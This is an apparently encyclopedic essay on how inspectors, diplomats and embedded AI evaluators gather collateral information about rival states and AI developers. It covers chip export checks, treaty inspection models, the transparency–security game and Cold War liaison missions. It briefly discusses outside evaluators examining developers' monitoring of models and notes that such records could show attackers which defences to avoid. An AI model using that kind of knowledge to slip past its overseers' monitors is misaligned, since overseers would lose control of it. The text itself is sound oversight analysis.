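# Inspectors and accredited representatives as sources of information about rival AI developers and states

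## Who is let in, by what right, and to check what

States and companies that distrust each other sometimes check each other's promises by admitting outsiders. At the end of the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors lived beside missile plants in each other's countries. Embassies keep attachés who report on the host country's armed forces. Since October 2026, a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has worked inside the AI developer Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Several proposals for international agreements on AI depend on similar visits to data centres and developers. In each case, visitors also learn things they did not come to check, called collateral information. A host that shows enough to prove compliance may also help a rival, a conflict known as the transparency–security trade-off.

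### A visit to a data centre in Johor

In September 2024 an official from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees export controls, visited a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. The tenant was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had begun buying Nvidia's AI chips that summer and took about a billion dollars' worth in three months. US law barred the same chips from China, and the official came because the purchases looked too large. According to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025), whose account of the visit rests on three unnamed people, some of the Nvidia equipment was still in its boxes. That looked suspicious because a company can show boxed equipment to a visitor and then ship it elsewhere, but US officials had no conclusive evidence that chips had gone to China. Megaspeed says it complies with all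 applicable laws.

The official had no treaty right to be there. Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, as its trade ministry said in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. US agents checked Megaspeed again in June 2025, this time with Singaporean police, in what CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* calls a "voluntary" check. The pressure behind a voluntary check is commercial. Nvidia also sent its own staff to Megaspeed's sites, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December 2026 that the staff had the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia's general counsel then stopped sales to the company, according to the testimony in Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted*.

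A person who enters a data centre hall to count servers can also see which generation of chip the tenant runs, how the machines connect, how much spare power and cooling the building has, and perhaps whose equipment stands in the next row. The names of customers are especially valuable. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reported that Malaysian rules do not oblige data centres to name their end users, and that people in the industry estimate about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. An American official who obtained a customer list in 2024 would have learned something about Chinese AI developers that nobody had agreed to disclose.

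Two years later the same list would have been part of the job, because in November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule that requires licences for chips when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other places. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes the rule as closing the gap between shipping chips and renting them out remotely. What counts as collateral information therefore depends on the purpose of the visit, which can widen.

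Visitors also pass on what they learn. According to the New York Times' sources, US officials shared their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia after the 2024 visit. Singapore's home ministry disputes its part of this account, saying it first learned of the American interest in June 2025, CNA reports.

### The visitors

An *accredited representative* is a person whom one state formally appoints and another admits. The term covers diplomats and attachés, whose duties under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 include finding out about the host country by lawful means and reporting home. It is also used in aviation. When an aircraft crashes abroad, the state where it was built or registered may appoint a representative to take part in the host state's investigation.

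An *inspector* acts for a rival state or an international body and has an agreed right to enter a site and check a stated claim. This right is narrower than a diplomat's general permission to observe, but it covers places no diplomat could enter. The official in Johor did an inspector's work without this right and had only the host's permission.

An *auditor* checks a company's records or conduct against a standard and is usually paid by that company. Megaspeed has hired a US law firm as an auditor to count its chips and verify its compliance with export rules.

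An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI developer with access close to an employee's. The METR team at Anthropic is the clearest case so far. Its six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting.

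| Visitor | Sent by | Paid by | Reports to | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomat or attaché | Home government | Home government | Home government | Expulsion; immunity bars prosecution by the host |
| Accredited representative in an air accident investigation | A state with a stake in the flight | That state | The host's investigators and the home authority | No fixed penalty, though the rules forbid disclosure without the host's consent |
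| Inspector from a rival state | That state | That state, with some costs on the host | That state | Removal from the agreed list of inspectors |
| Inspector from an international body | The body's secretariat | Member states' contributions | The secretariat | Discipline or dismissal; loss of immunity in serious cases |
| Auditor | A firm that the company hires, sometimes because a regulator insists | Usually the company | The company, sometimes a regulator | Contract claims, lost business |
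| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation, at the developer's invitation | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | The developer and, where the terms allow, the public | Loss of access, contract claims |

Visitors sent by a rival government have the least to fear from the host's courts. Embedded evaluators, by contrast, depend on the host for access and sometimes for income. Anthropic directly pays its first named embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but has discussed pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions this alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against having other significant commercial ties with the developers they assess. Anthropic's criteria, in *An update on independent evaluators*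 (2026), exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company.

Evaluators differ in what they may see and publish. Anthropic has three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest need the company's permission to publish, and those in the middle do not. Those in the highest, which so far includes only METR, can also publish without approval and get near-employee access. Anthropic may still ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

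The host's own staff can also face penalties. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 and said they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them publicly said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, an evaluator who relies on conversations with employees will learn less if the employees think talking is dangerous.

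### Three ways to supply inspectors

Treaties have drawn their inspectors from three places. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, identifies these places from a database of arms control agreements.

In the *party-on-party* model, the states inspect each other, so everything an inspector notices goes straight to the rival government. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union worked this way, as do nearly all two-party treaties.

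In the *agreement-established* model, the treaty creates a new body with its own staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, has about a hundred inspectors who are international civil servants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that such a body suits treaties with many members because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and because a state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

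In the *delegated* model, the parties assign inspections to an existing organisation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, assigned them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957.

An international body puts a secretariat between the inspector and any rival government, but its staff are still nationals of member states, and they go on to other jobs. That may matter more for AI than it did for chemistry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, compared with perhaps $500,000–3 million for senior engineers at leading AI developers. They raise the gap as a problem for recruitment and retention, but it is also a problem for secrecy, because the most likely next employer of a good AI inspector is a competitor of the companies the inspector has visited. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new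 organisation modelled on the OPCW and advise against giving the task to the IAEA.

### Visits by schedule, by suspicion, and at the gate

A *routine inspection* checks what the host has declared. Under nuclear safeguards, states report how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors return regularly to measure it, compare the building with its declared layout and service the surveillance equipment (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Inspectors gained this right slowly. The IAEA's model agreement on inspections dates from the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency was founded, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). That paper proposes trial inspections of only the largest AI data centres, designed to protect trade secrets.

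Routine visits miss whatever the host has not declared. A *challenge inspection* is meant to cover that gap by letting one party name a suspected site, which inspectors then visit at short notice. This right is more intrusive because the accuser picks the place, and a state could name a site merely out of curiosity. In practice, states have tended to underuse the right rather than abuse it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states leave it unused when the suspect has a powerful patron, and they suggest that anomalies in computing data should trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation.

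*Portal monitoring* stations inspectors permanently at a facility's gates. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies the idea to AI. Both sides would watch the doors of a data centre for chips going in or out, and perhaps also the network connection, since a model can be sent out over it. Permanent inspection of private businesses already exists in American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless federal inspectors are on site. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites this precedent in its draft treaty.

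States also watch each other without asking, using *national technical means* such as satellites and signals interception. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to any source that needs little or no access: heat signatures seen from above, electricity use, customs records, large payments, and whistleblowers. A state could evade each of these, for example by burying a data centre, placing it inside a power station, or spreading the computing over many small sites. A visit therefore has to be judged by what it adds to the partial information the rival already has.

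### Monitoring, verification and intelligence

*Monitoring* is gathering data about an activity. *Verification* is judging from such data whether a party is keeping a commitment. *Intelligence collection* is gathering data for advantage, whether or not any commitment exists. Malaysia's trade ministry insisted on the distinction between monitoring and verification in November 2026, after its officials had visited data centres where Megaspeed's affiliate was a tenant. The ministry said the visits were regular monitoring and should not be read as clearing the company.

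A single electricity reading can serve all three purposes. Wasil and colleagues point out that the energy reaching a data centre gives a rough estimate of the computation done there, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For illustration, if a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second runs at 40% of that rate and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, it performs about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At that rate, a site that draws 50 megawatts for 90 days uses 3.9 × 10¹⁴ joules and could have performed about 10²⁶ operations.

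Taking the meter reading is monitoring. If a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP, comparing the compute implied by the reading with the cap is a step towards verification, but someone must still show that the site was training one model and not serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that the pattern of power draw may also help to show this. An analyst in the rival's capital who wants to know how large a model to expect next spring needs the same compute figure. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates are coarse and may catch only large violations, which limits their use to the analyst as much as to the inspector.

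States also give information to inspectors. Baker describes how national intelligence agencies voluntarily send the IAEA tips about suspected secret sites, which its inspectors then investigate. Refusing all contact with intelligence services would make an inspectorate easier to trust but worse at finding hidden facilities.

### What there is to examine

Physical objects are the easiest to check. A visitor can count *chips*, read their serial numbers and look for tampering. In a *data centre*, the visitor can measure the size and power supply and compare the floor plan with the walls to look for hidden rooms containing undeclared machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as deployable now, though labour-intensive. It contrasts them with the top level of an earlier auditing scheme, which adds destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring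 for active deception. That scheme's designers called this level not yet feasible. Counting also has limits. In December 2025 Nvidia said its visits to Megaspeed had confirmed that the chips were where they should be, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* (2025). A year later Nvidia's chief executive described boxes that his staff had felt discouraged from examining.

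The number and location of chips are sensitive because a rival could use them to judge a competitor's strength, but knowing them would not make the rival any stronger. States have shared more sensitive information than this. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

A *training run* is the computation that produces a model. Its total size is sensitive in the same way as a chip count, but its contents can reveal the developer's method. Wasil and colleagues mention agreements that might require particular training data or algorithms, and an inspector could check such a rule only by examining that method, perhaps through the code reviews and document audits they list for visits to developers.

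*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training. Outside testers have often seen only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the worst incidents arise while a developer is using an unfinished model internally. This is a good safety argument for earlier access, but such access also brings outsiders closer to models that competitors have not yet seen.

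The remaining objects are records. *Logs* show which jobs ran on which machines and what an AI system did, step by step. *Evaluation results* show what a model can do and where it fails. *Safety procedures* include how a company monitors models in use and responds to bad behaviour; Apollo Research gives the example of checking whether a company's monitors cover every deployment. Most of this material is sensitive because it could embarrass the company or show an attacker which defences to avoid. Logs are more awkward because a single file may also hold a customer's data or part of the training method.

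The secrets most worth stealing are the weights and the training methods. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That is too much to memorise, so a thief needs a device or a network connection, and guards can look for both. But a training method that took a year to find may fit in a few sentences, and a visitor who understands it can remember it without carrying anything a search would find.

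## What formal theory says about letting a rival look

Arms races are expensive, and rivals whose relative strength barely changes during one could have saved the money by agreeing not to arm. The usual explanation for why they seldom agree is that each side fears secret cheating, but a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it likes. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states hardly ever make that offer because of the transparency–security trade-off, and its mathematical model shows when a visitor's extra knowledge ruins an agreement.

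### The game

The model has two states, A and B. B might arm, and A might respond. In each of an unlimited number of periods, they divide a set of disputed issues worth 1. Each period runs as follows.

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers B a share of the disputed issues. The costly action could be an invasion, sanctions or a matching arms build-up.
2. B chooses to be open or closed to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
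3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in arms. An investment may succeed or fail. Success becomes known at once, because B wants to use its new strength in bargaining.
4. If the investment fails, A may still detect the attempt. Detection is more likely when B is open.

Openness may improve A's prospects in a conflict and worsen B's, since inspectors can recruit sources or note which buildings to bomb. Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either accepts this or fights. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix adds that B stays closed to deny A an advantage in the fight, not to hide the arming, which A fully expects.

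### A deal without access

In a *closed deal*, B promises not to arm, A gives B a larger share in return, and A checks the promise with its own satellites and spies. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

where

- δ is the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one
- λ is the chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds
- τc is the chance that A detects a failed attempt while B is closed
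- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning everything there is to share minus what the two sides would get without a deal
- k is the cost to B of one period's investment
- W is what the future is worth to B once it has armed
- V is what the future is worth to B if the deal collapses before it has armed.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the gain from arming multiplied by its chance of success, minus the cost. The left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating. A can reward B with no more than the surplus, and can withdraw the reward only if it learns that B tried to arm, either because the arming succeeds or because A detects a failed attempt.

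This example uses illustrative values, not Coe and Vaynman's: δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 1 and W − V = 4. If A detects 5% of failed attempts per period, the left-hand side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) × 1, or about 0.14. The right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.28. B would cheat, so there is no deal. The two sides balance when the detection rate reaches about 22%. If B could arm twice as fast (λ = 0.2), the rate would have to reach about 62%.

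This minimum level of detection is the *transparency requirement*. It is well below certainty, because A only has to make cheating not worth the risk. A state that needs more detection than its satellites and spies can provide must ask for access.

### A deal with access

An *open deal* has to meet two conditions. The first is the inequality above with τo, the chance of detection when B is open, in place of τc. S and V may change too, because A can now punish cheating by attacking while B is still exposed. The second condition is new:

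1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is A's value from a conflict that starts while B is open, and V is again B's value if the deal collapses after B has closed itself. The right-hand side is everything there is to share, now and in the future. The left-hand side adds together each state's best alternative to the deal. A's is to exploit what its inspectors have learned, and B's is to expel the inspectors and arm. The 1 is the current period, which the two states have already divided. If the alternatives together are worth more than the total, no division of it will keep both states in the deal.

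In the example, the total is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Suppose that a conflict now would destroy 1, leaving A with 17 and B with 2, and that B would get 6 once armed. These figures match the earlier S and W − V. Suppose also that inspections raise detection to 0.4, well above the 0.22 that A needs. If the inspectors' collateral information shifts half a point of conflict value from B to A, X is 17.5 and the left-hand side of the second condition is 19.8, so the deal survives. If it shifts a whole point, X is 18 and the left-hand side is 20.3. The deal then fails, although it still passes the detection test by 0.44 to 0.38, and B would be right to refuse the inspectors even if it did not intend to cheat.

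That ceiling on how much A may learn is the *security requirement*. An open deal exists only if some level of access is high enough to meet the first requirement and low enough to meet the second. Coe and Vaynman show that if access revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, cheating would give B no advantage over arming without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of the race as long as B complied.

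How quickly a state's security falls as inspectors gain access depends on what else is at the sites they visit. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear explosive material with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and needs a few large plants. Weapons work is small and quick, and a state can pass it off as conventional explosives testing at any of many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit all of them. A neutral inspectorate that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would in principle keep the rival from learning what else inspectors saw, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no intelligence service had infiltrated it.

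### Warships, soldiers and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three cases that differ in period, weapons and type of state: Iraq after 1990, where Saddam Hussein feared inspectors would help overthrow him; the superpowers' Cold War talks; and the great powers' negotiations between the world wars. The interwar case is especially useful because the same governments, in the same years, limited one kind of weapon and failed to limit others.

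The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships. They did not provide for inspections, which none of the powers thought necessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty judged in 1932 that there could be no real doubt about how many ships a rival had or how large their guns were. Espionage could miss a small excess in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought this hardly mattered. This was a closed deal, and it held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned the limits.

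Armies and air forces were harder to watch. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly from trained civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with both problems. After 1919 the Allies had closely supervised German disarmament, including the separation of civil from military aviation, and both Britain and France believed that the supervision had worked. France demanded inspections in any agreement on land or air forces because it had no other way to be sure that Germany remained weaker.

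Britain refused inspection. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that stocks of war material had run so low that the country's safety depended on nobody else knowing. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised under the Locarno treaty to defend France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown France that the promise was worth little. American officials similarly worried that inspections might show Japan how weakly the United States defended the Philippines. The conferences produced no limits on land or air forces.

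The British papers are good evidence because officials gave these reasons in private, where they did not need a respectable excuse. But the papers fit the model only loosely, because B in the model fears that the monitoring state will use what it learns against B, while Britain mainly feared disappointing a friendly state. The American fear about the Philippines is closer to what the theory describes.

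Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains differences between weapons by two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, given its physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. Monitors need more access when the two uses are harder to tell apart. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more a visitor learns about other things. The two properties give four combinations.

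| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspectors would learn too much, but states can often do without them: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections and can usually bear them: nuclear material | The "dead zone": cyber weapons, armed drones, satellites since about 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies in this way and compared the ratings with the record of negotiations. Five fell into the dead zone at some point, and only one of those, biotechnology, produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Five is a small sample and the ratings rest on judgement, but satellites are informative because they moved between categories. The superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, when spacecraft had few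 uses and military ones looked different from civilian ones. They failed three times to ban anti-satellite weapons after spacecraft had become versatile and common.

AI in general appears to belong in the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes this and predicts that general arms control for AI will fail, but argues that states could still control the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The computing behind AI is easier to classify. A large training cluster is a visible industrial plant that draws a great deal of power, but Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve academic research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. If a limit on the size of training runs applied regardless of their purpose, inspectors would not have to tell these uses apart. Coe and Vaynman mention an interwar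 equivalent, a ban on all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. It would have been easy to verify but very costly to the economy.

### Which tools make inspection safer

The prospects for an agreement depend on the monitoring technology as well as on what is monitored. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, identifies three ways a new technology can change them.

One is *unilateral monitoring*, what a state can see without permission. Improving it allows more closed deals and can also make inspections less harmful to the inspected state's security. A state loses little when an inspector learns the location of a base that commercial satellites photograph every day.

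Another is *demonstrable control over information*, which means that the inspected state can limit what a tool collects and confirm afterwards that the limit held. Vaynman compares a fixed camera with a human inspector. The host can set the camera's resolution and line of sight. It can choose where the inspector walks and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot stop the inspector from looking sideways or find out what the inspector remembers. The monitoring state, in turn, may have to reveal how an advanced sensor works to prove that the sensor is harmless.

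The last is *concealment*. A better hiding technique makes an agreement harder if it hides violations and easier if it hides only unrelated secrets, and most techniques probably hide both.

Vaynman applies these tests to AI as a monitoring tool and expects it, on balance, to make agreements less likely. AI can sort satellite images faster than analysts can. But the inspected state cannot know what a rival's AI will extract from data that look harmless, and the rival will not open its systems to show what they can do. Part of her case rests on evidence, now old, that researchers could fool image classifiers with a sticker. The concern about inference does not depend on that evidence, and it becomes more serious as the systems improve.

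### Who decides how much proof is enough

Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. As Daley points out, neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

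Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that such judgements drive the outcome. In her account, states agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the treaty and think workable checks will not cost too much. Players who do not want the treaty exploit the technical difficulties to block it. Daley describes one example from her history of the test ban. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but its effectiveness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as fatal.

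A fixed standard of proof would leave less room for this. American officials have traditionally used the Baker–Nitze test. *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*, a talk published by the Hudson Institute, describes it as the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Somebody still has to decide which violations are significant. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has said it suspects that some people call proposals unverifiable to cover their opposition, though it accepts that most arms control proposals raise real doubts.

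Coe and Vaynman reply that the politics are difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe. Each government refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks, so the hawks can always cite that refusal. If access were safe, governments would grant enough of it to end the argument.

That works against hawks who want better proof, but not against hawks who want the weapons. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete test ban was not a priority even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Coe and Vaynman could answer that an administration that values testing for its own sake sees no gain in a ban, so their model predicts no deal. But then something other than the trade-off prevented the agreement, and historians would have to establish in each case whether both governments wanted one. That question is hard to ask within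 Coe and Vaynman's model because it treats each state as a single actor.

### How the problems could feed each other

Daley combines the two accounts. He imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. The agreement would allow any run that a party declared and let the other side monitor, so it would only give each side warning.

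Each side would worry about what its rival could infer from the data it handed over. Even summary reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable its machines are, especially if the rival combines them with satellite images, hiring records and publications. So each side holds data back. The gaps leave doubt about compliance, and opponents at home use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and revives the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle because a rival can use it to infer more from the same records, including records it stored years earlier.

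As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He does not claim that anyone can yet do this for AI computing against a hostile state, and he expects such measures to slow the cycle but not end it.

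Each step in this argument is plausible, but no formal model or data supports the cycle as a whole. The cycle could end if each round of restrictions removed more risk than it added doubt, because the two sides would then settle on some level of access. Daley recommends joint trials before a treaty, which could show whether the cycle tends to continue or settle. Scientists from many countries spent two decades testing detection methods that the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty later adopted, but Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long.

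### When being seen is an advantage

Coe and Vaynman assume that openness never improves B's position in a conflict. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who helped found arms control theory around 1960, were more concerned with wars that start because each side fears the other is about to strike. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, Schelling (1960) argued that a state can strengthen its own military position by cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack. On this view, a state that is not preparing an attack gains when its rival can see this, because the rival then has less reason to strike first.

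The case for the Open Skies Treaty, under which members fly observation aircraft over each other's territory, rests on the same logic. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Vaynman mentions critics who said that Russia was using the flights to study American infrastructure. The treaty's supporters and these critics could both be right, since the same photograph can show that no army is massing and where the power stations are.

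West Germany offers more direct evidence. In 1967 its officials were negotiating nuclear inspections and feared that the Soviet Union would use them for industrial espionage. They still wanted Moscow to look because, as Vaynman and Volpe found in the archives, they recognised that inspections would show that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb and so reduce the Soviet incentive to attack.

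Coe and Vaynman answer in a footnote that a state would disclose any helpful information with or without a treaty, so such information cannot decide whether a deal is possible. This is persuasive for facts that a state can prove by itself, such as the existence of a new missile, but less so for the absence of something. West Germany could announce that it had no bomb programme, but this meant little until an adversary had been able to check.

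Exposure seems to reassure a rival or endanger the host depending on what there is to see. Evidence that a state has no hidden weapons calms its rival, but learning that its arsenal is empty, as Britain's nearly was, may tempt the rival to take advantage. An inspection often supplies both kinds of evidence, and the host cannot always choose which the visitor will notice.

### Where AI strains the assumptions

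Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI, and most of the doubts make agreement look harder.

*A lead might become permanent.* Coe and Vaynman assume that B can make only modest progress in each short period before A reacts. But if the first state to build a very capable AI could keep its lead for good, the prize W − V would be enormous. In the worked example, raising the prize from 4 to 11 raises the necessary probability of detection from 0.22 to 0.99. At 12, even certain detection is not enough, because B has a one-in-ten chance of success before A can react. Daley limits his proposal for mutual warning for this reason. It appeals to states that expect leads to be temporary, but a state that expects to win outright has no motive to join. The prize would be smaller if both governments believed that the winner might lose control of its own system. With a prize of 2, the deal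 in the example would hold at the original 5% chance of detection, without inspectors.

*Success might stay secret.* In the model, B announces its new weapon to gain bargaining power. A government with a much better AI might prefer to use it quietly, for hacking or further research. A would then lose the only warning it is guaranteed in the model.

*The measure might stop tracking the danger.* A warship of a given tonnage had roughly the same power throughout a treaty's life. But AI training methods improve, so a run below an agreed computing limit could later produce a model that the limit was meant to prevent. Daley adds that developers can get new abilities from a finished model without another training run, by giving it more computing time to reason.

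*Honest states might look guilty.* Coe and Vaynman leave out false alarms. They say that a modest rate would not change their results, but that a higher rate would make a deal harder to sustain. Outside estimates of AI computing are too coarse to rule out false alarms. If A punished every suspicious reading, B would gain less by complying.

*Ending inspections might not restore secrecy.* In the model, B can end inspections and so deny A the chance to fight while B is exposed. This is reasonable for information that goes out of date, such as the position of mobile missiles, but much less so for a training method, which an inspector can remember. A would still know the method after B expelled the inspectors, and could use it to build a better AI model of its own. B would therefore have to treat the loss of secrecy as permanent when deciding whether to admit the first inspector.

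## Accredited representatives: diplomats, liaison missions and accident investigators

Governments admitted each other's observers long before they negotiated inspections. Embassy staff may report anything they learn lawfully, because an embassy is not there to check a single fact. The host government protects itself by controlling where they go and sending home anyone it no longer wants.

### Diplomats and attachés

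Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations allows diplomats to observe and report on the host country "by all lawful means", and the host decides much of what counts as lawful. Article 41 obliges diplomats to respect the host's laws and stay out of its internal affairs, and Article 26 lets the host close areas to them for national security. During the Cold War, both superpowers closed large parts of their territory to each other's diplomats.

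A host that catches a diplomat spying cannot prosecute unless the diplomat's own government waives immunity. But under Article 9 it can declare any diplomat unwelcome at any time, without giving a reason, and the home government must then recall that person or end the posting. The host therefore never has to reveal how it caught the spy. However, the other government usually expels someone in return, and the host loses some of its own reporting from that country.

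Attachés are embassy staff who follow a specialised subject, most often the armed forces. Article 7 of the Convention lets the host require military attachés' names in advance for approval, so it knows who they are and why they have come. They attend exercises and arms fairs by invitation, read the military press, talk to officers and compare notes with attachés from other embassies. They learn mostly what the host chooses to show or cannot hide, but unlike a satellite they can ask questions. An attaché who followed AI could go to conferences, get to know researchers and watch from a public road as a data centre was built, but the Convention would give the attaché no right to enter it.

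### The military liaison missions in Germany

The occupation of Germany produced a far more intrusive arrangement. Under agreements of 1946 and 1947, the Soviet commander in Germany and his British, French and American counterparts admitted small uniformed missions from the other side. The Soviet Union accredited 31 British, 18 French and 14 American members, who worked from Potsdam in East Germany, and sent as many of its own to each country's zone in the west.

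The liaison missions' official job was to carry messages between headquarters and look after their own nationals. The American agreement also promised travel without escort or supervision, except to places where military units were stationed, and the missions used this freedom to collect intelligence. Small teams in marked cars photographed trains carrying tanks, noted vehicle numbers to locate units, and searched the rubbish that troops left after exercises for letters and manuals. Over four decades they learned what normal activity looked like, which helped them judge whether unusual movements might be preparations for war.

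The missions could learn more from an accident than from months of driving. In April 1966 a Soviet Yak-28 interceptor crashed into a lake in the British sector of Berlin. While members of the British mission dealt with Soviet officers on the shore, divers secretly removed the engines and parts of the radar. Specialists examined the equipment before Britain gave it back.

The Soviet command declared roughly a third of East Germany off limits to the missions. East German security police followed the missions' cars and sometimes rammed them. In March 1984 an East German lorry hit a French mission car near Halle and killed Philippe Mariotti, a warrant officer.

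On 24 March 1985 a Soviet sentry shot Major Arthur Nicholson of the American mission beside a tank shed at Ludwigslust. Soviet soldiers stopped his driver from giving first aid, and Nicholson died there. Soviet officials said he had been in a restricted area and had ignored a warning. American officials said the site was outside any restricted area and the sentry had fired without warning. The United States expelled a Soviet attaché but did not close the missions. The Soviet defence minister expressed regret in 1988, and the missions continued until German reunification in October 1990.

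Both sides probably kept the arrangement because it was reciprocal. A government that closed the other side's missions would have lost its own, along with a source of warning that satellites could not fully replace. Both also feared a surprise attack, so each had some interest in letting the other see that it was not planning one, as Schelling had argued. The missions were also easier to accept because much of what they learned went out of date, since a unit's location in May was of limited use by September.

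### What accreditation permits after an air crash

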